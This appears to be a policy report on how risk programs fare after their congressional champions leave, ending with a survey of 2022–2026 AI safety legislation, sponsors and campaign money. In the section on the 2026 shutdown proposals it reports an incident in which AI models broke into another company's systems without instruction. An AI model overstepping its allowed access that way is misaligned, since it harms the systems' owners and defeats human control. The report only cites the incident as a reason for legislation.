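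No member since 2013 seems to have made the program a personal cause as Lugar did. Fortenberry resigned in 2022 and Feinstein died in 2023. Schiff, now a senator, signed the 2025 letter asking for more funding for the asteroid telescope. Some members still follow the Energy Department's side of the work. At hearings on the 2027 budget, they brought up the proposed cuts to the department's nonproliferation funding and staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

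For 2026 the administration requested $282.83 million for the Pentagon's threat reduction program, and Congress appropriated exactly that amount, according to the White House budget office (OMB, 2026). No member of Congress won the program extra money, whereas the asteroid telescope received more than the White House had requested that year.

For 2027 the administration proposed $221.3 million for CTR, a cut of 22 percent. The Department of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026), which uses the Defense Department's new name, explains the cut as a way to match the national defence strategy and get allies to share more of the burden. It gives the same explanation for most of the other programs it covers, whose combined budget would fall by 17 percent. The administration does not appear to have singled CTR out, and still calls the program its "foremost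 and most comprehensive tool" against the spread of these weapons.

The work continues on a smaller scale and still covers biological, chemical and nuclear security. In August, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency announced that it and the Pentagon agency that manages CTR had removed a dangerous source of radioactive cobalt from Guatemala, though CTR may not have funded the removal (NNSA, 2026).

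### How far each prediction came true

Helmke was wrong about the program, which survived, and half right about Russia. If by "Nunn-Lugar" he meant American help in securing Russian weapons, that ended within three years of his warning. He expected it to end because nobody in Congress would resist anti-Russian politics, but Russia ended it. In 2014, the one time those politics could have decided the matter, Congress dropped the harshest conditions without Lugar's help. Helmke's description of Congress has held up better than his forecast, since the program still has no single champion.

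Luongo was right that the program would not disappear. More than fourteen years later, it has a law, a budget line and an agency to run it, and it has continued after the cooperation with Russia that was its original purpose ended. In October 2012 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wondered whether Congress would still value the program without Russia, but Congress has continued to fund it.

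His forecast concerned only the program's survival, however, and the program lost half its budget between 2014 and 2026. The end of work in Russia and the one-time Ebola money explain much of that decline, and Lugar could not have prevented either. He might have prevented the cut proposed for 2027. At $61.5 million, it is smaller than the increase Congress approved in 2007, when he was in the Senate to ask for more.

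## What statistical studies show about programs and their patrons

The asteroid survey, federal climate research and Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) all outlasted the members of Congress who championed them. How much their survival proves depends partly on how often federal programs end.

### How often federal programs die

The most thorough count of program terminations is in *After Enactment* (2010), by the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. *After Enactment* followed 2,059 federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that 197 ended. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, a program had about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, and a 4 to 5 percent chance of either ending or changing substantially. Programs that survived about a decade became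 steadily safer, partly because interest groups and agency staff had built up around them.

These risks are small in any one year, but they add up. A program with a 1 percent yearly risk of death has a 0.99¹⁰, or 90 percent, chance of surviving ten years, so about one such program in ten dies in its first decade. If the yearly risk of either dying or changing substantially is 4.5 percent, only 63 percent of programs get through the decade without doing either.

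Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, told the Niskanen Center, a Washington research organization, that about 15 percent of programs end within 20 years. If the risk had stayed at 1 percent a year, 18 percent would have ended, so the yearly risk in the second decade must be nearer 0.6 percent. Patashnik thinks people believe programs last forever because they look at survivors such as Social Security and never hear about the ones that ended.

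### The hazard model

Berry, Burden and Howell studied whether a program is more likely to die when the party that created it loses seats. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a program still alive in a given year will die in that year. Comparing the share of programs that died would have been misleading, because newer programs had less time to die before the data ended. In the hazard model, a program created in 2000 and still alive when the data ended three years later counts as three years of survival, with no assumption about what happened to it afterward.

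The model multiplies a baseline risk by a factor that depends on each program's circumstances. In the most common version, the factor is *e* raised to the power *b* × *x*, where *x* is the circumstance, such as the number of seats the enacting majority has lost, and *b* is a coefficient estimated from the data.

Suppose that *b* is 4, an invented value, and that *x* records the loss as a share of all seats. A ten-point loss is then 0.10, and the multiplier is *e*^0.4, or 1.49. A yearly risk of 1 percent becomes about 1.5 percent, and the chance of death over ten years rises from 10 percent to 14 percent. If *x* recorded the loss in percentage points instead, it would be 10, and the same effect would need a coefficient of 0.04. Using a coefficient of 4 with percentage points would give an absurd multiplier of *e*^40.

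A loss of ten percentage points also differs from a loss of 10 percent of a party's seats. A majority party that holds 60 percent of a chamber and loses 10 percent of its seats drops only six percentage points.

Berry and colleagues found that programs were more likely to end or change when control of Congress passed to the other party, especially if the new Congress was ideologically distant from the one that created them. Terminations jumped in 1981, Reagan's first year in office, and cuts jumped again after the 1994 change of control. When the former majority lost an average of 10 percent of its seats, the growth rate of program spending fell by about 4 percent. The University of Chicago reports this as a fall in spending itself, which would be a much harsher result, since a program whose growth slows may still get more money each year.

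By these measures, the climate research program was at an age when programs are at high risk of being ended. Congress had passed the Global Change Research Act only four years before the 1994 election, in which the majority party lost about 11 percent of all seats. Even so, the program was more likely to survive than not. With a base risk of 1 percent a year, even a tripled risk would leave 97 programs in 100 still running at the end of the year.

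### Parties, sponsors and the meaning of death

*After Enactment* measures how well parties do but doesn't track individual sponsors. If a champion retires while the same party keeps its majority, the model records no change. When the majority does change, some of the apparent effect of party may come from champions losing their committee chairs, and the study can't separate the two effects.

The study also leaves out military and foreign programs. CTR is in the defence budget and works abroad, so Richard Lugar's defeat could not have appeared in the data even if they had run to 2012.

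Termination is a crude measure for programs like these. The asteroid survey had a legal duty from 2005, but NASA made almost no effort to fund that duty for several years. A study that counted terminations would have listed the program as surviving throughout, or might have left it out because it was such a small part of NASA's budget.

Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied the repeal of laws in a later book, *Congress in Reverse*. As Patashnik described their results to the Niskanen Center, the chance of repeal rises for about ten years after the president signs a law. He regards this as confirming the earlier study. Both studies find that old laws are safer, but Berry and colleagues find a roughly level risk during the first decade, while Ragusa and Birkhead find a rising one. If the risk does rise, a champion who leaves in the eighth year leaves when it is near its highest.

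Ragusa and Birkhead also found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that only the majority party supported than one that both parties supported equally, even if the total number of votes was the same. This suggests a lower risk of repeal for Nunn–Lugar, which the Senate approved 86 to 8, and for an asteroid law that a Republican named after a Democrat. But the subject of a law may explain both its support and its survival. Nobody campaigns against finding asteroids, so the survey might have been just as safe with support from only one party.

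Stuart Kasdin studied how the government pays for social programs. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he distinguishes yearly appropriations by Congress from entitlements, which pay everyone who qualifies, and from tax breaks. Programs that use entitlements or the tax code are more likely to survive. Surveys, research and weapons security all depend on yearly appropriations, the weakest of the three arrangements. However, social programs have recipients who can vote, and Kasdin's results may not apply to programs without such recipients.

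### When a senator leaves

The best measurement of what is lost when a single member of Congress leaves comes from lobbying. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue immediately fell by 24 percent and did not recover. The loss was larger if the senator had been senior or had held powerful committee posts.

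Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes an earlier version of the paper, which found that the drop in lobbyists' revenue after a senator left office did not continue an existing trend. The drop also appeared among lobbyists connected to a small group of senators who had left unexpectedly. These checks matter because a senator who is losing influence might decide to retire, and the lobbyist's clients might be leaving for the same reason. In a column, *“Revolving Door” Lobbyists* (2010), the three economists put the loss at 20 percent, or $177,000 a year.

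The lobbyists knew just as much about policy and procedure after the senator left, but they had lost a person who would take their calls. *From the Halls of Congress to K Street* reports that other researchers reached similar conclusions. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi found that connections raise a lobbyist's revenue more than expertise on an issue does, and McCrain found that ties between former and current staff are also valuable.

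For a small risk program, the study is evidence about access. Rafe Pomerance was never one of these former aides, but he had to find a new committee for climate hearings whenever his current ally lost the power to call one. An outside advocate whose only ally in Congress retires may be in a similar position to the lobbyists in the study.

The 24 percent fall in lobbyists' revenue is weaker evidence about the program itself. It reflects what clients were willing to pay, and clients can drop a lobbyist within months, whereas a law stays in force until Congress changes it. Even lobbyists, who sell connections, kept about three-quarters of their revenue. The 24 percent figure is therefore not a good estimate of how much an agency's budget will fall.

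### Chairs and federal money

The earmark figures that cast doubt on the value of an Appropriations seat come from a larger study, *Cardinals or Clerics?* (Berry and Fowler 2016), which used decades of data on federal spending and committee assignments. It compared changes in spending for members who gained or lost a post with changes for colleagues whose posts stayed the same.

Berry and Fowler found that committee seats had almost no effect for ordinary members, even where an effect should be easiest to see. A seat on the Agriculture Committee, or on the appropriations subcommittee for agriculture, did not bring a member's constituents more farm spending. The exceptions were the chairs of the appropriations subcommittees, whose gains they say came at the expense of the rank and file. Their summary for the journal that published the article also lists the subcommittees' ranking members as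 exceptions (Berry and Fowler call both groups "cardinals"). If that is right, a subcommittee chair whose party loses the majority may keep some influence over money as ranking member. This would not have helped George Brown or Sam Nunn, who had led authorizing committees.

In *Measuring the Influence of Political Actors on the Federal Budget*, Hammond and Rosenstiel (2020) challenge the result for ordinary members. They argue that spending is the wrong thing to measure, because agencies, contractors and delays affect where and when the government spends the money Congress appropriates. They compared Berry and Fowler's spending data with their own record of military construction appropriations. According to PoliSciData's summary, they found no link between committee posts and money in the spending data, but a strong one in the appropriations.

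Military construction is unusually easy to direct to a particular place, so this doesn't prove that committee members have as much influence over everything else. But it is a good reason to doubt that ordinary seats are worthless. It also bears on the asteroid telescope, because four senators asked for an appropriation in 2025, and a study of later spending in their states might miss whatever their letter achieved.

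Rosenstiel (2024), in *Distributive Politics of Grants-in-Aid*, explains how a chair who seeks money for their own state can also help other states. A chair from a poor state can write a grant formula that favours all poor states. Rosenstiel tests this on education grants, whereas an asteroid survey has no grant formula for a chair to adjust.

Berry and Fowler (2018), in *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs*, found that becoming a chair brought members more campaign money as well as success with bills. Clients also paid more for lobbyists who had once worked for the new chair. Donors began to give more shortly before a member took over. This complicates the before-and-after comparison a little, because a member's influence may start to grow before the promotion.

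### How much a chair's bills achieve

Berry and Fowler used Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman's Legislative Effectiveness Score to measure members' success with bills. It counts a member's bills at five stages, from introduction to law, and gives more weight to important bills. The average House score in each two-year Congress is 1.

Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) found in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* that becoming a committee chair roughly quadruples a House member's effectiveness score. Experience as a chair seems to help too. According to figures in Good Authority, a politics site, chairs in their first three terms in the post were about four and a half times as effective as the average member, while those in their fourth to sixth terms were six times as effective. Some of that difference may be due to selection, since poor chairs are less likely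 to last six terms. Brown had served only two terms as chair before the 1994 election, after which Republicans limited all chairs to three terms.

Chairs have since become less productive. House committee chairs turned an average of only 1.3 of their own bills into law in 2019–20, and subcommittee chairs 0.6 (Vanderbilt University, 2021). Older studies may therefore overstate what a program loses today when its champion gives up a chairmanship.

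The score also leaves out much of what the champions did. Crosson and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores amendments, work behind the scenes and obstruction. The Nunn–Lugar program began as an amendment to someone else's bill, and the asteroid instruction of 1990 was never a bill. Leaving out obstruction matters most when a program needs defending, because quietly stopping a hostile amendment does not raise a member's score.

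### Experienced staff and their departure

Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, estimated how much of an office's output comes from its staff and how much from the member. They used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, which cover about 15,000 personal staffers, and focused on the roughly 2,800 who moved between offices. If an office starts writing more bills when a staffer arrives, and the staffer's old office starts writing fewer, the staffer is probably the reason. Output changed as soon as staffers moved, with no sign of a change beforehand. Kao and Ji conclude that staff account for at least 40 percent of the gap between offices that write many bills and offices that write few.

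The average staffer in Kao and Ji's data stays in Congress for just over two years and earns a little under $45,000 a year. A 15-year asteroid survey would outlast seven such staffers in succession. Kao and Ji also found that one good staffer can usually replace another in the same office, but that good staff achieve more when they work for an effective member. A champion's aides may therefore accomplish less after moving to a colleague with little interest in the program, even if they know it just as well.

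Crosson and colleagues used staff records for 1997 to 2013 to test whether staff experience matters, comparing members with themselves over time. They found no statistically significant benefit from more experienced legislative staff for the average House member. But for chairs, an extra seven and a half years of combined staff experience went with a full additional point on the effectiveness score, which is as much as the average member's total score. New members scored about 11 percent higher for every five years of staff experience, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to 21 percent.

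A single experienced aide can be valuable in any office. Wiseman and Volden's *Memo* on congressional staffing reports that five more years' experience in a member's longest-serving legislative aide is associated with a 17 percent higher score. None of this proves that experience is the cause, because a member who chooses to focus on legislation may hire experienced aides to help and would have passed more bills anyway.

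A 1995 reform provides better evidence of causation. The new Republican majority abolished the House's legislative service organizations, a small group of official caucuses that could use House funds to employ staff. The reform took staff from the members who led these caucuses but not from their colleagues. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* compares the leaders with similar members of their own party before and after the change, and finds that the leaders became less effective. Comparing members within parties matters because all Democrats lost power that year. However, the leaders may also have lost status, and much else in the House changed at the same time.

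Most of these studies cover personal or caucus staff, but the aides who did most for the risk programs, such as Terry Dawson on asteroids, often worked for committees. Kao and Ji cite a 2023 study by Ommundsen, which found that committees with experienced staff produce more legislation. This finding fits the case histories fairly well, but it is a correlation and doesn't show whether such staff protect a particular program after its champion leaves.

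### The missing study of sponsors who leave

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows many federal programs after their sponsors leave Congress. Such a study would be difficult, partly because no public record identifies a program's champion. A bill's sponsor is easy to look up but may not be the champion. Dana Rohrabacher championed the asteroid survey but did not sponsor the NASA act that ordered it, and some sponsors do little for a program after introducing the bill.

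Some members believe that leaving Congress endangers their projects, at least local ones. In October 2022, Roll Call's *Uncertainty swirls around earmarks for departed lawmakers* quoted two retiring Democrats whose projects depended on unfinished spending bills. Representative Price had $36 million in the House versions and thought his projects would be "in great jeopardy" if the decision slipped past December. John Yarmuth of Kentucky, who had $18 million at stake, worried that Republicans would win the majority and stop funding such projects, which would have endangered his even if he had stayed. These were one-time grants that Congress had not yet approved, so they resemble a program awaiting its first appropriation more than an established one.

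The low death rate is another obstacle. Suppose three programs each had the ordinary 1 percent yearly risk of ending during the ten years after they lost their champions. The chance that all three would survive is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. If losing a champion tripled the risk, the chance would still be 40 percent. The survival of the asteroid survey, climate research and CTR is therefore compatible with champions mattering very little or a great deal.

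A proper test would need far more programs than that. By a standard calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the risk over three years requires about 750 programs that had lost a champion and another 750 that had not. *After Enactment* covered 2,059 programs, and most of them probably never had a champion, meaning someone who worked on them for years.

Budget changes would be easier to study, because Congress cuts programs much more often than it ends them. A researcher would have to use appropriations, for the reasons Hammond and Rosenstiel give, and look for champions who died or left office unexpectedly. There may not be many of them.

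## Who sponsors AI safety legislation, 2022–2026

AI safety legislation, meaning laws against severe harm from advanced AI, is too new to show how a program fares decades after its champion leaves. Between 2022 and 2025, Congress, California and New York each passed a law that dealt wholly or partly with such harm, and five legislators did most of the work on these laws. Some have already moved on, and by January 2027 at least four of the five will have left the legislature that passed their law.

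### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In December 2022 Congress passed a law telling the government to study and prepare for events that could set back human civilization or cause extinction. The law, in *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the US Code, gives as examples pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from "emerging technologies". George Brown, Al Gore and Sam Nunn had worked on several of these dangers separately.

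Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, and Rob Portman of Ohio, its ranking member, wrote the Act. They introduced it on 23 June 2022, and the committee approved it by voice vote on 3 August, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The ten senators present included two Republicans who would later sponsor AI bills, Mitt Romney of Utah and Josh Hawley of Missouri. Alex Padilla, who helped Portman revise the text, was one of the four senators who asked for more money for the asteroid telescope in 2025.

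The committee's version would have set up a standing group of senior officials from across government, led jointly by a representative of the president and an official of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Peters and Portman then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence act, as Nunn and Lugar had done with their second amendment in 1996. Their amendment, which appeared in the Congressional Record (2022) on 11 October, dropped the standing group and gave its work to the secretary of homeland security. Under the final law, the secretary shares the work with FEMA's administrator and gains no new authority except to coordinate the required assessments and reports.

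| Duty | Deadline in the law | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report assessing the risks | 23 December 2023, then every ten years | An assessment appeared around the end of October 2024 |
| Plan for protecting civilians after a catastrophe | None | No public sign of one |
| Exercise to test the plan | One year after the plan | No public sign of one |
| Report on the exercise | One year after the exercise | No public sign of one |

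The research organization RAND wrote the assessment, which was late but substantial, through a centre it runs for the Department of Homeland Security. The Act does not mention AI, but the department and FEMA asked RAND to cover it as one of six hazards. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) found that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, though not from asteroids or supervolcanoes. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and found little evidence for estimating it.

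Congress had asked for expert estimates of the combined risk over 30 years. Willis and colleagues explain why they do not focus on probabilities. That choice is defensible for AI, but it is not quite what the law required. It is also unclear whether the department ever sent Congress the formal report. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, treats the assessment as the department's own publication, but Willis and colleagues describe it as useful for FEMA's response to the Act, which suggests the response was still to come.

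The rest of the Act seems to have lapsed. Congress wanted a plan for supplying food, water, shelter and public safety after a disaster that had knocked out transport, communications, energy, health care and water systems. *Title 6—Domestic Security* ties the deadline for the exercise to the plan and the deadline for the final report to the exercise, so an agency that never writes the plan is never late with either. Auditors could show that NASA was behind on its asteroid survey because the law set a percentage and a year, but this part of the 2022 Act sets no similar target. The Act also authorized no money, although another part of the October amendment, on preparing communities for technological hazards, had its own authorization of appropriations.

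Portman retired on 3 January 2023, eleven days after the president signed the Act. Rand Paul of Kentucky, who had not been at the August meeting, succeeded him as the committee's senior Republican. But Portman's departure can't be the whole explanation, because Peters chaired the committee for two more years and could have called a hearing when the first deadline passed. Peters may not have cared enough about the plan, or may have expected little from an agency with no money for it. He did not run for re-election in 2026 and leaves the Senate in January 2027. The law requires the next assessment in December 2033, almost seven years after the second of its two authors leaves Congress.

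### Romney, Hawley and Blumenthal

Romney followed a timetable similar to Portman's, with less success. In April 2024 he, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine published a plan for federal oversight of the most advanced AI models. They were mainly concerned that such models might help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or carry out a major cyberattack. That December, they and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review developers' safeguards.

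Romney had announced his retirement more than a year earlier, and the bill expired with that Congress on 3 January 2025, the day he left. Congress had just finished the year's defence act, so there was no obvious larger bill to attach it to. By then the bill could serve only as a draft for someone else to take up. All four of Romney's partners stayed in the Senate, including Hassan, who had also cosponsored the 2022 Act, but none appears to have reintroduced the bill.

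Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have worked on the subject for longer. In 2023 they led the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, Blumenthal as chair and Hawley as ranking member, and held hearings with the heads of AI companies and prominent researchers. That September they published a framework that would have required developers of advanced models to get a licence from an independent body. Two years later they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to an Energy Department testing program before release and fine those who refused at least $1 million a day.

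Their partnership lasted through the change of majority in January 2025, when Blumenthal lost his subcommittee chair. Lugar's alliance with Nunn had the same advantage, since one of the two was always in the majority. Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley faces voters soon, as Blumenthal's term runs to January 2029 and Hawley's to January 2031. Congress has not passed their bill, and unless both houses act in the next few weeks, it will expire with the present Congress in January 2027 and they will have to introduce it again.

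Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, and Dick Durbin of Illinois, who have both worked on AI legislation, will retire in January along with Peters. Tillis and Peters sponsored a 2024 bill on safeguards for the government's own use of AI. Durbin joined Hawley in 2025 on a bill to make AI developers liable for harm their products cause.

### The shutdown proposals of 2026

The bills of 2026 respond to an actual incident. In July, a bipartisan group of members introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The members cited a recent incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone instructing them to. The asteroid 1989FC gave Congress a similar reason to act in 1989, although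 it missed Earth.

In the House, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a federal AI regulator. More shutdown proposals followed in November, from California and Congress within a week of each other. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for corporate risk managers, makes a good objection to all of them. A law that authorizes a shutdown must also settle what evidence would justify one and who may order it, and somebody has to test the procedure in advance.

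The objection is a particular problem for the July bill, which would give the power to the department that was legally required from 2022 to help plan for catastrophes and apparently never produced the plan. If the bill became law, its sponsors would need to keep checking that the department was prepared to use the power, possibly for years in which nothing went wrong.

### Scott Wiener and California's two bills

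Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if they caused a disaster. Many technology companies and Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone was using them for something dangerous.

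Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill that drew on their report. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or a way to shut down a model. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

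SB 53 is good evidence that it helps to create a program when its champion stays in office. Wiener had learned roughly what Newsom would accept from the governor's objections to the first bill, and he still had a seat, a staff and the trust of the groups that had worked on it. Romney wrote his bill with only weeks left in office, so he could not revise it after a setback.

Wiener ran for Pelosi's House seat when she retired. His opponent in November 2026 was Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Lotz (2026) reports in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* that Pelosi endorsed Chan. Before the election, Pho (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* that the candidates shared that goal but disagreed about how to achieve it. The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reports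 that Chan conceded and Wiener won.

San Francisco would therefore have sent a supporter of AI regulation to Congress either way, but Wiener is likely to spend much more time on the issue. He told an Axios event on 3 December that the new Congress should take strong action within its first 100 days. Lotz reports that Wiener wants to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop more capable AI, at least until there are strong safeguards. He would also limit the computing power that companies may use for research and training, and create "a real regulator". These demands go far beyond SB 53 and further than SB 1047, and a first-term member seems unlikely to get all of them through in 100 days.

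### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Democrat who had worked for the software company Palantir, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after getting legislative leaders to agree to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Newsday called it one of the most sweeping state attempts to control AI.

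Bores also ran for Congress, for the Manhattan seat of the retiring Democrat Jerry Nadler, but lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Lasher won 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 35.0 percent, according to the late count in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary usually decides the election, and Lasher is due to take Nadler's place in January.

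Lasher's win is less of a defeat for AI regulation than it looks. He had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026) reports that Bores had strong union support, but that Lasher was Nadler's chosen successor and had most of the local party leadership behind him. Lasher's advantages could easily account for his four-point margin even without AI money.

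Bores's defeat kept out of Congress someone who had written an AI safety bill, negotiated over it with a governor and defended it against well-funded opponents. Lasher is likely to vote for such bills, but most federal programs get plenty of votes and very little sustained work from members like him. He may turn out to be an exception, though he has many other interests, and voters did not elect him mainly for his views on AI.

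### The campaign money

The largest spender against Bores was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give money directly to a candidate. Its donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. By June it had raised more than $100 million and entered nearly 30 races. It says it favours regulation but wants Congress, not the states, to write the rules.

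Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, but accounts differ on how much others spent for him. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* reports about $11 million from Public First Action, a group that favours regulation and gets substantial funding from the AI company Anthropic. AInauten counts $19.26 million from all groups with ties to Anthropic. The two figures probably measure different things. That would also explain why Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* puts AI spending on both sides at roughly $20 million, while AInauten's figures add up to more than $27 million.

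Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future on either count, and he still lost. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is not a neutral observer, since Encode AI campaigns for AI safety laws. The attacks surely made Bores better known, but so did the advertising on his behalf, and nobody can separate the two effects from a single primary.

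Public First Action supported Wiener too. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that his campaign received more than $3 million from the group, although federal donation limits mean that the group must have spent nearly all of it independently. The total may be higher, because Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, reported in October that the group had put "another" $3 million behind him. For comparison, Wiener's own campaign had raised $5.7 million by late October, more than twice as much as Chan's, according to *The Astroturf Network’s Choice*, a hostile account by The Phoenix Project, a local group.

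Opponents of both men argued that an AI company was paying to elect its own regulators. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Wiener replied, according to Newsroom America, that the group backed him because no other American lawmaker had got AI regulation passed before he did. That is an exaggeration, since Colorado passed a law on discrimination by AI systems in 2024, but Wiener did write the first major state law on AI safety.

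Wiener's positions are a better defence than his explanation. He had started work on SB 1047 long before Public First Action spent anything on him. In November he told interviewers that he found a new report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, "very concerning". Many readers took the report as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement, which Wiener wants to block. Someone doing Anthropic's bidding would be unlikely to make blocking it his main demand. Nobody will know whether pressing that demand would lose him Public First Action's support until he has to run again in 2028.

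In the November elections, most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the industry's largest general election bet, in South Carolina. Public First called this a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But it was a bad year for Republicans everywhere, so most of these candidates might have lost whatever their views on AI. Still, the results suggest that opposing the industry is not especially dangerous for a candidate. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his State Senate race after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, and he made a point of attacking the super PACs.

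### The defenders of the state laws

Wiener, who wrote SB 53, takes his seat in Congress in January 2027, the same month that Newsom, who signed it, finishes his last term as governor. The law will remain in force without them. California's attorney general can still seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation, and the emergency services office will still receive incident reports. In November, Newsom's administration recommended that the state also set baseline safety standards. That proposal will need a new sponsor in the legislature and the support of the new governor.

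New York loses even more of the people who worked on its law. Bores, the main author, and Lasher, a cosponsor, both gave up their Assembly seats to run for Congress and won't be there in 2027. Gounardes is the obvious person to defend the act in the State Senate. The new office in the Department of Financial Services may also help, since it will have staff whose work depends on the law. But most of the act takes effect only in January 2027, and the office has had little time to build the relationships that protect older agencies.

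Neither state's legislature is likely to repeal its law soon, since Democrats control both and the laws are popular with the groups that campaigned for them. Preemption by Congress is the more serious threat, and only members of Congress can vote against it. Wiener opposes broad preemption, arguing that states serve as laboratories for policy. From January he will be better placed to defend SB 53 against preemption than he was in Sacramento, but he will have less power to stop California from enforcing the law weakly.

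### Two institutes without a statute

Governments have also created AI safety bodies without new legislation. In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a task force that had started that year with £100 million. That same week the Biden administration announced an American institute with the same name, housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both were to test advanced models and study how to make them safer.

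The leaders who founded both institutes were out of office within 15 months. Sunak's Conservatives lost the July 2024 election to Labour, and Donald Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day, and the director of the American institute left a few weeks later.

The British and American governments both kept their AI institutes but renamed them. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he kept the center as the industry's main government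 contact for testing. The administration's AI plan that July gave the center more duties, including evaluating Chinese models.

Legislative champions had little to do with this. Members of Congress did try to give the American institute a legal basis in 2024. Maria Cantwell and Todd Young led a bill in the Senate, and Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu led one in the House. Both bills got through committee with bipartisan support, but Congress passed neither before the session ended. Appropriators did fund the institute, allowing it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024 in the statement accompanying the spending law.

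The American institute probably survived because the new administration had a use for it. Officials worried about competition with China wanted people who could test models, and companies preferred dealing with one technical office to dealing with many agencies. The asteroid search had benefited similarly when the Obama administration wanted somewhere to send astronauts. The British institute had a further advantage, because a prime minister normally controls Parliament and does not have to fight separately for its funding each year. It was still testing advanced models at the end of 2026.

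But an executive that can create a body this way can also change its purpose without anyone's approval. Trump did not need a vote in Congress to drop "safety" from the American institute's name or give it new priorities. By contrast, his administration had to work around the Global Change Research Act to stop the climate assessments, and it may still have to defend that in court. A statute would not have guaranteed the AI institute's budget or protected its staff, but it could have given the institute specific duties that outsiders could ask a court to enforce.

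### The Congress of January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control on 3 January. Wiener joins a majority that, according to Pho (2026) in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, appears ready to regulate AI comprehensively for the first time. Every AI bill still pending will expire with the old Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills with new numbers and new cosponsors and, in many cases, work with new committee chairs.

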